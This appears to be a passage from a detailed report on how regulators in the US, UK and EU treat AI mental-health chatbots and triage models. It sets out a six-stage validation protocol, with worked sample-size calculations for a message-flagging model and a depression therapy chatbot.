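A device maker normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what limits it will stay within. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. Final guidance on these plans dates from August 2025, according to Moen.

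Such a plan could cover changes a company makes to its chatbot's instructions, with a fixed set of crisis tests repeated after each change. It works less well when the chatbot runs on another company's model. GPT-5's replies about severe symptoms changed greatly between August and October 2025 under the same name, and a device maker using it could not have described that change in advance.

Speakers at the November meeting disagreed about who should keep checking these systems. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team thought developers should do the testing while the FDA audited their process. Researchers from MIT wanted companies to give outsiders the technical access to run their own simulated crises. Abrams wanted companies to analyse possible drift before authorisation. These proposals are compatible, and outside access might have exposed the change to Tessa sooner.

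In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the proposals would base risk on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers of general models could give the FDA confidential technical files for device makers to cite, but each device maker would still have to show that its finished product works.

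The paper also suggests assessing a model's competence somewhat like a doctor's. According to Digital Health Insights, after initial tests a product might go through anything from an analysis of old records to a "shadow deployment" in a clinic. There, the model runs on real cases without affecting care. This would suit a triage model, because clinicians could compare its ratings with their own, but not a therapy chatbot, which has to talk to patients to have any effect.

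One of the agency's questions is whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. The trade makes more sense for rare harms than for benefit, because benefit is hard to measure without a comparison group. Comments closed in October, and the agency received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington expects that formal policy could still be months or years away.

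### A pilot without prior authorisation

The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets the agency choose not to enforce premarket authorisation requirements for selected devices, including some for depression or anxiety. Some patients may therefore get AI therapy from a device the FDA has not authorised. Devices in the pilot must support outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician and must not pose a potential serious risk. Companies collect data during the pilot, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation later.

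By 21 August 2026, the FDA had selected four companies for its digital device pilot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. One is Limbic, whose new service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice agent to deliver 20-minute CBT sessions by phone to people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review the sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. Another is SonderMind, whose app is meant for use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that the app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or PTSD.

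The agency suggests that applicants submit performance goals, a statistical plan and a proposal for regular reports, but its list does not include a control group. A goal based on improvement from patients' starting scores could be too easy to reach, since even the waitlist group improved in the Therabot trial. The agency may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, so participating patients could have less protection than in an ordinary trial.

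### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from a product's intended purpose. Under its February 2025 guidance on digital mental-health technologies, a product with a medical purpose generally counts as a device if it does more than simple tasks such as displaying fixed text. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, in Class I, mostly certify their own products, but an outside body must check those in Class IIa. Limbic was the first company to get a mental-health AI product certified in Class IIa, according to Fierce Healthcare. Certification does not mean that a product is better than the alternatives; in Limbic's own trial, a PDF workbook did as well as the company's app.

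The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments are worth using. In 2023, it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety. NHS services could offer them with a therapist's support while the companies collected more evidence. These were structured treatment programmes, not generative chatbots, so the recommendations do not apply to products built on language models. NICE also publishes an evidence framework for digital products, under which products that diagnose or treat need more evidence than those that only inform.

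The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so an outside assessor must review it. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI devices that need such a review, including rules on data quality and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The Act separately requires companies to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI, even if the product is a general-purpose chatbot that makes no medical claim.

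### US state laws on AI therapy

Several US states have moved faster than the FDA, mostly by restricting who may offer therapy or what a chatbot must tell its users.

| State | In force from | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell users' health information |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not claim that an AI system can provide professional mental-health care |
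| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it |
| New York | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to an AI |
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a published procedure for suicidal thoughts and extra protections for minors |

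None of these laws requires a clinical trial. Utah comes closest, because it offers a legal defence to companies that keep a detailed safety policy, involve licensed therapists in development and test whether their chatbot is riskier than therapy with a professional. Illinois, by contrast, allows professionals to use AI for administrative work, but not to let it talk with clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. The law would seem to rule out a service like Unpacked even with a clinician watching. This ban protects people from bad products while the evidence is thin, but it has no built-in exception for chatbots that perform well in trials.

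### What reporting guidelines cover

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what researchers should include in a published study. Many medical journals ask authors to follow one. Five are especially relevant to mental-health models.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| CHART (2025) | Tests of chatbots that give health advice | The model's version, the prompts and the dates of the tests |
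| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or evaluation of language models for health care | Who labelled or rated the text, and how far they agreed |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | The reference standard, and how the model's results compared with it |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early clinical use of AI that supports decisions | How clinicians used the advice, and any errors or harm |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI | The version tested, how people worked with it, and an analysis of its errors |

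Some studies need more than one checklist. A randomised trial of a depression-screening chatbot that also measured its accuracy would need both CONSORT-AI and STARD-AI. DECIDE-AI is designed for AI systems that advise a person who makes the decision, so it is a poor fit for a therapy chatbot that patients use alone.

Following these guidelines would fix several problems with existing research. For example, CHART's checklist includes the model's version, which many chatbot studies leave out. But the guidelines only cover reporting and don't set a minimum for how well a model must perform. A study could meet every item in STARD-AI while reporting that a model missed most people with depression, as GPT-4.1 Mini apparently did in the SCID interviews. Similarly, a company could advertise a trial as "CONSORT-AI compliant" even if the chatbot did no better than the control.

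### Readiness frameworks and professional advice

Researchers have also proposed broader lists of what to check before release. One of the best known is READI, which Elizabeth Stade and colleagues published in 2025 specifically for mental-health AI. Its six parts are safety, privacy, equity, effectiveness, engagement and implementation (whether a real service could use the tool as intended). READI is useful for spotting gaps. For example, the Kai trial provided evidence on effectiveness and engagement but excluded the people for whom safety matters most. But READI does not specify how much evidence each part needs.

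Current research covers those parts unevenly. Salinas-Layana and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hua and colleagues, which found that evaluations concentrated on user experience and neglected safety, privacy and equity. Many teams also invented their own rating scales, so their results are hard to compare even when two studies use the same word for what they measured.

The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. It advised the public not to use them as a substitute for professional care, urged clinicians to ask patients about their use, and called for randomised trials and stronger regulation. At the FDA meeting a week earlier, the association's Vaile Wright had also asked for a public list of cleared mental-health tools. Such a list would help patients choose, but no generative chatbots have been cleared so far.

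Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental-health treatment. The Therabot trial had appeared by then but the larger Kai trial had not, so whether she was right depends on whether a small trial with a waitlist control counts as high-quality evidence. Neither association can stop a company from selling a chatbot, but both can influence what their members recommend.

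### Chatbots that make no medical claim

A general-purpose chatbot whose maker makes no medical claim may face none of the tests in this section. The chair of the FDA's committee opened the November meeting by saying it would not focus on widely available AI tools, and Covington notes that the 2026 discussion paper leaves open which generative products count as devices. Reporting guidelines apply only when someone publishes a study. The New York and California laws may cover some general-purpose chatbots, but they require crisis procedures rather than trials.

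Even if a company says its product has no medical purpose, the FDA could conclude otherwise from the product's design or distribution. That would be easier to argue for a dedicated health feature than for a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is designed to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People were already using it when Mount Sinai researchers published their evaluation.

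## A staged validation protocol, worked through with numbers

Regulators and reporting guidelines leave a health service to decide how much evidence is enough before it uses a model with patients. A staged protocol splits that decision into stages, each of which gives the model more influence over real care. Before each stage begins, the service writes down the result it needs.

Several published proposals divide validation into stages. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, adapted the phases of drug trials to medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) lists six stages that run from old records through silent running and a randomised trial to surveillance after release. For therapy models, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future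 of behavioral healthcare*, put safety first, followed by feasibility, acceptability and effectiveness. Raman and colleagues test task assumptions (about conversations) before outcome assumptions (about what people do afterwards).

The six stages below combine these ideas for two invented products. One is a model that reads patients' messages to a group of 16 clinics and flags those that need same-day contact. Each clinic receives 50 messages a day, of which 2% are urgent. The other product is a chatbot that offers 12 weeks of therapy for depression. These figures and the pass marks are illustrative, except where a source is named.

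### Stage 1: intended use and hazard list

| | Flagging model | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which decision will the flag change, and how could that hurt someone? | Who is the chatbot for, and how could it hurt them? |
| Design | Written statement and hazard list | The same |
| Professionals' task | Describe how staff handle messages now | Say which patients it would be unsafe for |
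| Go on if | Every serious hazard has an owner and a planned test | The same |
| Stop if | Nobody is free to answer flags the same day | Nobody can cover crises at night |

The statement for the flagging model might read: "The model marks messages from adult patients that a nurse should read at once. The nurse decides whether to phone. Staff read all other messages by the end of the next working day." The last sentence matters because flagging some messages can harm the patients whose messages are not flagged. The chatbot's statement might limit its use to adults with a PHQ-9 score of 10 to 19 whom a clinician has assessed, and exclude people with mania, psychosis or a current suicide plan.

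*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) offers five headings for a hazard list: fidelity to the treatment protocol, invented content, consistency, crisis safety, and performance across demographic groups. The list also needs to include failures outside the model, such as an alert that goes to a nurse on leave or a patient who cancels therapy because the chatbot seems good enough. Stade and colleagues suggest grading errors by severity. For example, missing a mention of suicidal thoughts is unacceptable, while getting the name of a patient's partner wrong is tolerable.

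### Stage 2: offline tests

| | Flagging model | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model find urgent messages in this service's records? | Does it avoid dangerous replies in simulated conversations? |
| Design | At least 100 stored messages | 3,000 independent conversations |
| Professionals' task | Two clinicians label each message separately | Write scenarios and check the LLM judge |
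| Go on if | Kappa is at least 0.70 and sensitivity at least 0.85 | No unacceptable failures |
| Stop if | Clinicians can't agree on what is urgent | Failures persist after repairs |

A service will usually start with published benchmarks. Raman and colleagues propose *BenchmarkCards* to help it choose among them. The benchmark's designers fill in one side of the card once, stating who wrote the test items and what the score measures. Each service then records whether those conditions hold for its own patients. Here is a shortened version for two benchmarks from earlier sections.

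| Question on the card | Reddit posts, for the flagging model | K-Bench, for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Forum users. Does not hold: patients write to their own clinic | A language model. Does not hold: patients are people |
| One message or several? | One post. Holds if the model reads messages singly | A conversation. Holds partly: therapy lasts for weeks |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model. Does not hold: a nurse decides | The model. Does not hold: the patient decides what to do |
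| What does the score measure? | Agreement with labels. Does not hold: the aim is contact with people in danger | A checklist. Does not hold: the aim is less depression |

The first two rows concern task assumptions and the last two concern outcome assumptions, which the service can test only in the later stages. Nobody has yet shown that filling in these cards improves decisions, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, but it takes little effort.

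The pass marks for the flagging model come from *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026), which sets out a minimum for testing a model on a service's own clinical notes. A hundred notes can reveal a bad model but are too few to show that a model is good. If half of them are positive and the model finds 85% of those, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 73% to 92%. A hundred messages picked at random would contain only about two urgent ones, so the service has to find additional urgent messages for the test.

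If the chatbot completes 3,000 conversations without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, by the 3/*n* rule. A single failure would raise that upper limit to about 0.16%. The team would then have to repair the chatbot and test it on new conversations, because it could pass the old ones just by being adjusted to them.

The conversations also have to be independent. If a chatbot always responds in the same way to a given scenario, running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10%. The Mount Sinai study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found this consistency in a scenario about a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The crisis banner appeared in all 16 runs when the description left out normal test results and in none of the 16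 that included them. Changing this irrelevant detail exposed the fault, and more repeats of either description would have added almost nothing.

Generating that many conversations requires simulated patients and an LLM judge, as in *VERA-MH* (2026). Teams that write the conversations by hand get far fewer. Before exposing any patient to their chatbot, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues had four researchers rate 816 exchanges from 48 conversations, 24 for each of two models. Even if a model had failed in none of its 24 conversations, its true failure rate could still have been as high as about 12% per conversation.

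### Stage 3: silent running

| | Flagging model | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model work on every message as it arrives? | Are its replies safe in real patients' conversations? |
| Design | 12,000 consecutive messages, with flags hidden from staff | One unseen reply in each of 300 patients' past conversations |
| Professionals' task | Label all messages without seeing the flags | Rate replies without knowing who wrote them |
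| Go on if | The lower confidence limit for sensitivity is at least 0.90, with at most 190 flags per 1,000 messages | No unacceptable replies |
| Stop if | Staff would have to read most messages anyway | It misses risks that the therapist noticed |

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent running before randomised trials, which cost much more. The FDA's discussion paper calls silent running "shadow deployment".

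Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, show why scripted tests are not enough. They tested recent models on 2,000 stored messages from Medicaid patients, of which 8.2% described a hazard such as an overdose, a heart problem or worsening mental illness. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81% of the hazards in scenarios scripted by doctors but only 30% of those in real messages. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 85% and 32%. Adding similar labelled messages to the prompt raised both models' detection rates to 100% on the scripted cases but made them worse on the real ones. The scripted set had only 27 hazards, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

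How many urgent messages does the silent test need? Suppose the model catches 95% of them, and the service wants the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 90%. The usual normal approximation gives:

n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² = 73 urgent messages

At 2% prevalence, collecting 73 urgent messages takes about 3,650 messages in all. The approximation underestimates the sample needed for percentages this close to 100, and an exact method requires about 140 urgent messages, or 7,000 in all. Even with that larger sample, a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would fail about half the time, because its observed sensitivity is as likely to fall below 95% as above it. Giving such a model an 80% chance of passing takes about 240 urgent messages, or 12,000 in all.

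The 16 clinics would receive that many in 15 working days. At half a minute per message, labelling them would take each clinician about 100 hours. Clinicians would have to read more messages if emergencies were rarer. Swaminathan and colleagues found crises in about 0.5% of messages at Cerebral, so finding 240 cases there would mean reading about 46,000 messages.

The limit on flags is based on the assumption that nurses will read ten messages to find one urgent one. The threshold for net benefit depends on the same kind of judgement. At a sensitivity of 95%, 19 of the 190 flags per 1,000 messages would be correct, which requires a specificity of about 83%. No system that Basu and colleagues tested came close. One simple word-based model caught 85.5% of hazards, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, and flagging that many at random would have caught 73%. Basu and colleagues count the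 model as meeting their target for use with clinician review, but a service using it would have to read nearly three-quarters of its messages, which leaves little reason not to read them all.

Silent running raises an ethical problem when the model flags someone in danger whom staff have overlooked. One solution is to hide the flags until late afternoon, then send any flagged messages that staff haven't dealt with to a separate safety clinician. The study can still compare the model with ordinary care, and patients don't have to wait for the results to get help.

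A chatbot can't run silently, but *DelusionEval* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It replays real conversation histories to a model and scores the model's next reply. With patients' consent, a service could do the same with past text therapy and have clinicians compare the chatbot's replies with the therapists'. If none of 300 replies is unacceptable, the true rate is probably below 1%. But the patient's next message was a response to the therapist, so a replay can't show how the conversation would have continued with the chatbot. *DelusionEval* mostly uses windows of up to 20 messages, partly because longer ones are hard to anonymise reliably.

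Approval for running a model in shadow mode is usually simpler than for a trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that governance teams at an NHS hospital trust approved its shadow-mode use of a chest X-ray model as a service evaluation. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the United States, an ethics board also has to consider whether the software is a medical device. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on how to run or report silent trials, so a service should publish its plan beforehand.

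### Stage 4: supervised use

| | Flagging model | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can nurses act on the flags without neglecting other patients? | Do the safety procedures work with real patients? |
| Design | Two clinics for eight weeks | 30 patients who already have a therapist |
| Professionals' task | Answer flags and record what they did | Approve or review every reply |
| Go on if | Nurses read 95% of flagged messages within two hours | Clinicians answer every crisis alert within 15 minutes |
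| Stop if | Other messages wait longer than before | A reply encourages self-harm, or an alert goes unanswered |

Problems at this stage often come from the setting. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet made it reject images or time out. Two clinics would generate about 19 flags a day, which would take roughly an hour to review at three minutes each. Saha and Edgcomb recommend naming the person who reviews flags, setting a maximum response time and recording each response. They also want failed outputs to be clearly marked, so that a nurse doesn't mistake a software error for a finding of no risk.

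A clinician could approve each reply to the first ten chatbot patients before they see it, though this is practical only in scheduled sessions. Clinicians could read the other 20 patients' conversations on the same day. Stade and colleagues call this kind of arrangement collaborative AI, and warn that busy therapists may stop checking properly. The service can test for this by planting errors, as in the automation-bias experiments.

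Thirty patients are too few to show that a chatbot is safe. Even if none of them has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. But if safety contacts are as common as in the Therabot trial, about four will occur, which is enough to reveal a wrong phone number or an alert that nobody received.

### Stage 5: randomised trial

| | Flagging model | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do more people in danger get a call the same day? | Is the chatbot nearly as good as therapy, and better than usual care? |
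| Design | Eight clinics with flags, eight without | 177 patients in each of three groups |
| Professionals' task | Answer flags; other clinicians label messages without knowing the group | Deliver therapy and cover crises; independent interviewers rate symptoms |
| Go on if | Same-day contact rises by more than chance would explain | At worst, it is less than 2 PHQ-9 points behind therapy, and it beats usual care |
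| Stop if | Fewer people in danger get a call | The safety board finds more serious harm with the chatbot |

For the flagging model, the trial has to randomise whole clinics, because nurses who get flags for some patients may pay less attention to the rest. Suppose staff now contact 60% of urgent patients on the same day and the service hopes to reach 80%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 82 urgent messages per group. But outcomes are more alike within a clinic, because the same staff answer the messages. If differences between clinics account for 5% of the variation and each clinic contributes 20 urgent messages, the sample has to be 1 + (19 × 0.05) = 1.95 times as large. Each group then needs 160 urgent messages, from eight clinics. Each clinic would receive its 20 in about a month, but a longer trial would show whether nurses start ignoring the flags.

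For the chatbot, the main comparison is a non-inferiority test against therapy delivered by people. The number of patients needed per group is:

n = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin² = 2 × 6² × 7.85 / 2² = 141

SD is the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores, here 6 points. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval and the 0.84 from 80% power. Allowing for 20% of patients dropping out raises the number to 177, or to 217 if 35% drop out, as in the Kai trial.

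With 141 patients per group, the confidence interval extends about 1.4 points on either side of the result. So the chatbot could pass if its patients scored 0.5 points worse than therapy patients, but not if they scored a full point worse. The formula assumes that the two treatments are equally effective. If the chatbot is really half a point worse, the trial needs about 250 patients per group for an 80% chance of passing.

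The 2-point margin is the most debatable number in the protocol. If therapy improves scores by 3.5 points more than usual care, a chatbot could lose more than half of that benefit and still pass. If therapy improves them by only 1 point more, a chatbot no better than usual care could pass. A 1-point margin would be more convincing but would take about 565 patients per group. The usual-care group provides some protection with fewer patients, because the chatbot also has to beat usual care, and detecting a 2-point advantage takes the same 141 patients per group.

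Dropout can also make a poor chatbot look non-inferior, since two groups that barely use their treatments tend to have similar results. The trial should therefore report both the intention-to-treat result and the result for patients who completed a minimum amount of treatment, and the chatbot should be non-inferior in both.

### Stage 6: monitored release

| | Flagging model | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
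| Question | Does it stay accurate? | Does it cause rare but serious harm? |
| Design | Regular checks of flagged and unflagged messages | Release in random order to about 9,400 people |
| Professionals' task | Label samples and investigate missed cases | Investigate every serious event |
| Go on if | Sensitivity stays above 0.90 | The planned analysis finds no important rise in harm |
| Stop if | Sensitivity falls clearly below 0.90 | Serious events rise beyond a limit set beforehand |

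A trial with 177 patients per group says almost nothing about rare harm. If 0.5% of patients have a serious event, such as a suicide attempt, about one would occur in each group. Even if the chatbot doubled the rate, its group would have only about two. To detect a rise from 0.5% to 1% with 80% power, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.005 × 0.995) + (0.01 × 0.99)] / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

A group this size would have about 24 serious events at the lower rate and 47 at the higher one. No single clinic could recruit that many people, so services would need to pool their data. They would also need a comparison group from the same period. If places open gradually, services can offer them in random order and compare the people who get them with those still waiting.

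Checking the results every week would eventually produce a false alarm by chance, so the safety board should fix the dates and limits for its analyses in advance. It should also decide who can switch the product off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in practice.

### The panel and its disagreements

The panel that sets the pass marks should include clinicians who handle crises, a nurse who will respond to the flags, people who have used mental-health services, a statistician and someone who understands the software. The chair should have no financial ties to the developer. A separate safety board should have the power to stop the study, because a panel that has spent a year on a product may be reluctant to abandon it.

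As at krisenchat, the rule for settling clinicians' disagreements can determine whether the model passes. Suppose at least two of three clinicians call 200 messages urgent, and only one calls another 60 urgent. The model flags 190 of the 200 and 30 of the 60. Its sensitivity is 95% if a message counts as urgent only when a majority says so, but about 85% (220 of the 260) if one clinician is enough.

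Basu and colleagues used a majority vote, with a senior doctor to settle disagreements. Their three reviewers agreed well on whether a message described a hazard, with a kappa of 0.82. For deciding whether a patient needs same-day contact, a more cautious rule would send any message that at least one clinician considers urgent to a senior clinician, who decides without seeing the model's answer. The panel should choose the rule before anyone sees results and publish the model's sensitivity under the alternative rules.

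The protocol also needs a rule for stopping the study. One option is to let any two members of the safety board pause it and require a majority to restart it. Pausing by mistake usually does less harm than continuing by mistake, as long as patients keep their usual care.

### Consent and crisis cover

An ethics board may waive individual consent for research on stored or silently processed messages, as one did for Basu and colleagues' study. Patients who will talk with a chatbot need to give consent themselves. They should know that it is an AI and that they can leave without losing other care. They should also know who reads their conversations, how soon, and when staff might break confidentiality. The chatbot should repeat the most important points later, because people in distress may not remember a form they signed weeks earlier.

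Crisis cover has to be available whenever patients can use the product. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues' platform emails the clinical team when a patient mentions suicide, but an email at 3 a.m. helps only if someone is on duty to read it. A trial could limit the chatbot to hours when a clinician is on duty or pay for overnight cover. At Therabot's rate, 177 chatbot users would need about 25 safety contacts. Each patient should also have a written safety plan with warning signs, coping steps and people to call.

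Research teams don't have to build all this from scratch. *Cloze* (Flathers, Cipriani and Torous, 2026) describes a free platform that records consent, model versions and prompts, and includes crisis instructions that individual studies can't remove. These instructions work only if the model follows them, and the paper doesn't claim that they guarantee safety.

### When a changed model needs retesting

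Saha and Edgcomb recommend validating again whenever the model version, the prompt or the patient group changes. In their own test on invented notes about self-harm, switching from Llama 3.2 to the larger Llama 3.3 raised precision from 59% to 98%, but recall fell from 99% to 97%. Two more missed cases in 100 could easily be chance, but a model can be much better overall without being better at finding cases, which matters most.

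How much to repeat should depend on what changed. One possible scheme is:

| Change | Flagging model | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, threshold or safety filter | Repeat stage 2, then run silently beside the old version | Repeat stage 2 with new conversations |
| New model version | The same, with a full-size silent test | Repeat stages 2 to 4, then randomise users between old and new |
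| New language or patient group | Restart at stage 2 | Restart at stage 2, including a trial |
| New purpose | Restart at stage 1 | Restart at stage 1 |

Running both versions on the same messages makes the comparison more efficient, because only the messages on which they disagree affect the result. Basu and colleagues planned for about 150 hazards to detect a 5-point difference in sensitivity between two systems. That is enough if the systems disagree on only 5% of hazards and the same system is right each time they disagree. If they disagree on 10%, the comparison requires about 310 hazards, or 15,500 messages at 2% prevalence.

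### Models change faster than trials finish

Developers replace models within months, and a trial can take years. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* appeared in May 2026, but its chatbot used GPT-3.5-Turbo as it was in October 2023. By the time such a result is published, a service may no longer be able to buy the model that was tested.

The early stages don't have this problem. With enough clinicians to label messages, the flagging model could finish its offline and silent tests in about two months. Raman and colleagues also argue that checking task assumptions needs only small samples and can save money later by showing which expensive studies are necessary. The chatbot trial would take about nine months in total if 20 patients join each week, with about 27 weeks for recruitment and another 12 for the last patients to finish.

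A service can keep using the version that passed, particularly if it runs an open-weight model that no developer can withdraw. Another option is an adaptive platform trial, which *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* discusses. New versions can join such a trial while it is running and share its comparison group, so testing another version takes one extra group of patients instead of two.

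The objection is partly right, because requiring a new nine-month trial for every update would leave patients with old models, which may be less safe. The retesting scheme avoids this by using shorter tests after an update, but this works only if a version with equally good replies helps patients equally well. Nobody has established that for therapy chatbots. The randomised comparison of old and new versions would test it at little extra cost. A first trial is still necessary.

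### People who have no care now

Delaying release also harms people who need care. About one in eight people worldwide live with a mental disorder, and there are far too few trained therapists, as *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* points out. Leung and colleagues note that the gap between need and available care is often especially large in low-resource settings. Withholding a purpose-built product also won't stop people from turning to general-purpose chatbots.

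Suppose 10,000 people with depression would otherwise wait a year. If a chatbot gave one in five a meaningful improvement they wouldn't have had without it, which is roughly what the Therabot trial suggests, the delay would deprive 2,000 people of that improvement. If it also doubled the rate of serious events from 0.5% to 1%, releasing it would cause 50 more of them. Services might disagree about whether to accept that exchange. Before a trial, though, nobody knows whether the chatbot would help 2,000 people or almost none, and the pooled results of existing trials suggest that Therabot's effect was unusually large.

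Testing also need not delay care as much as the objection implies. If a service has 2,000 people waiting and enough clinicians to supervise 500 chatbot users, 1,500 people will have to wait however the 500 are chosen. Choosing them by lottery helps as many people as any other method, and it creates a comparison group. Stade and colleagues add that the standard should be the risks and results of actual care, since human therapists make mistakes too.

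The argument for moving quickly is strongest where there are no clinicians, but the danger is also greatest there because nobody can answer a crisis alert. A service in such a place could start with something less ambitious. Flathers, Cipriani and Torous consider AI-delivered therapy premature, and the first study on their platform uses a chatbot to help people practise a thinking skill, with no claim to provide therapy.
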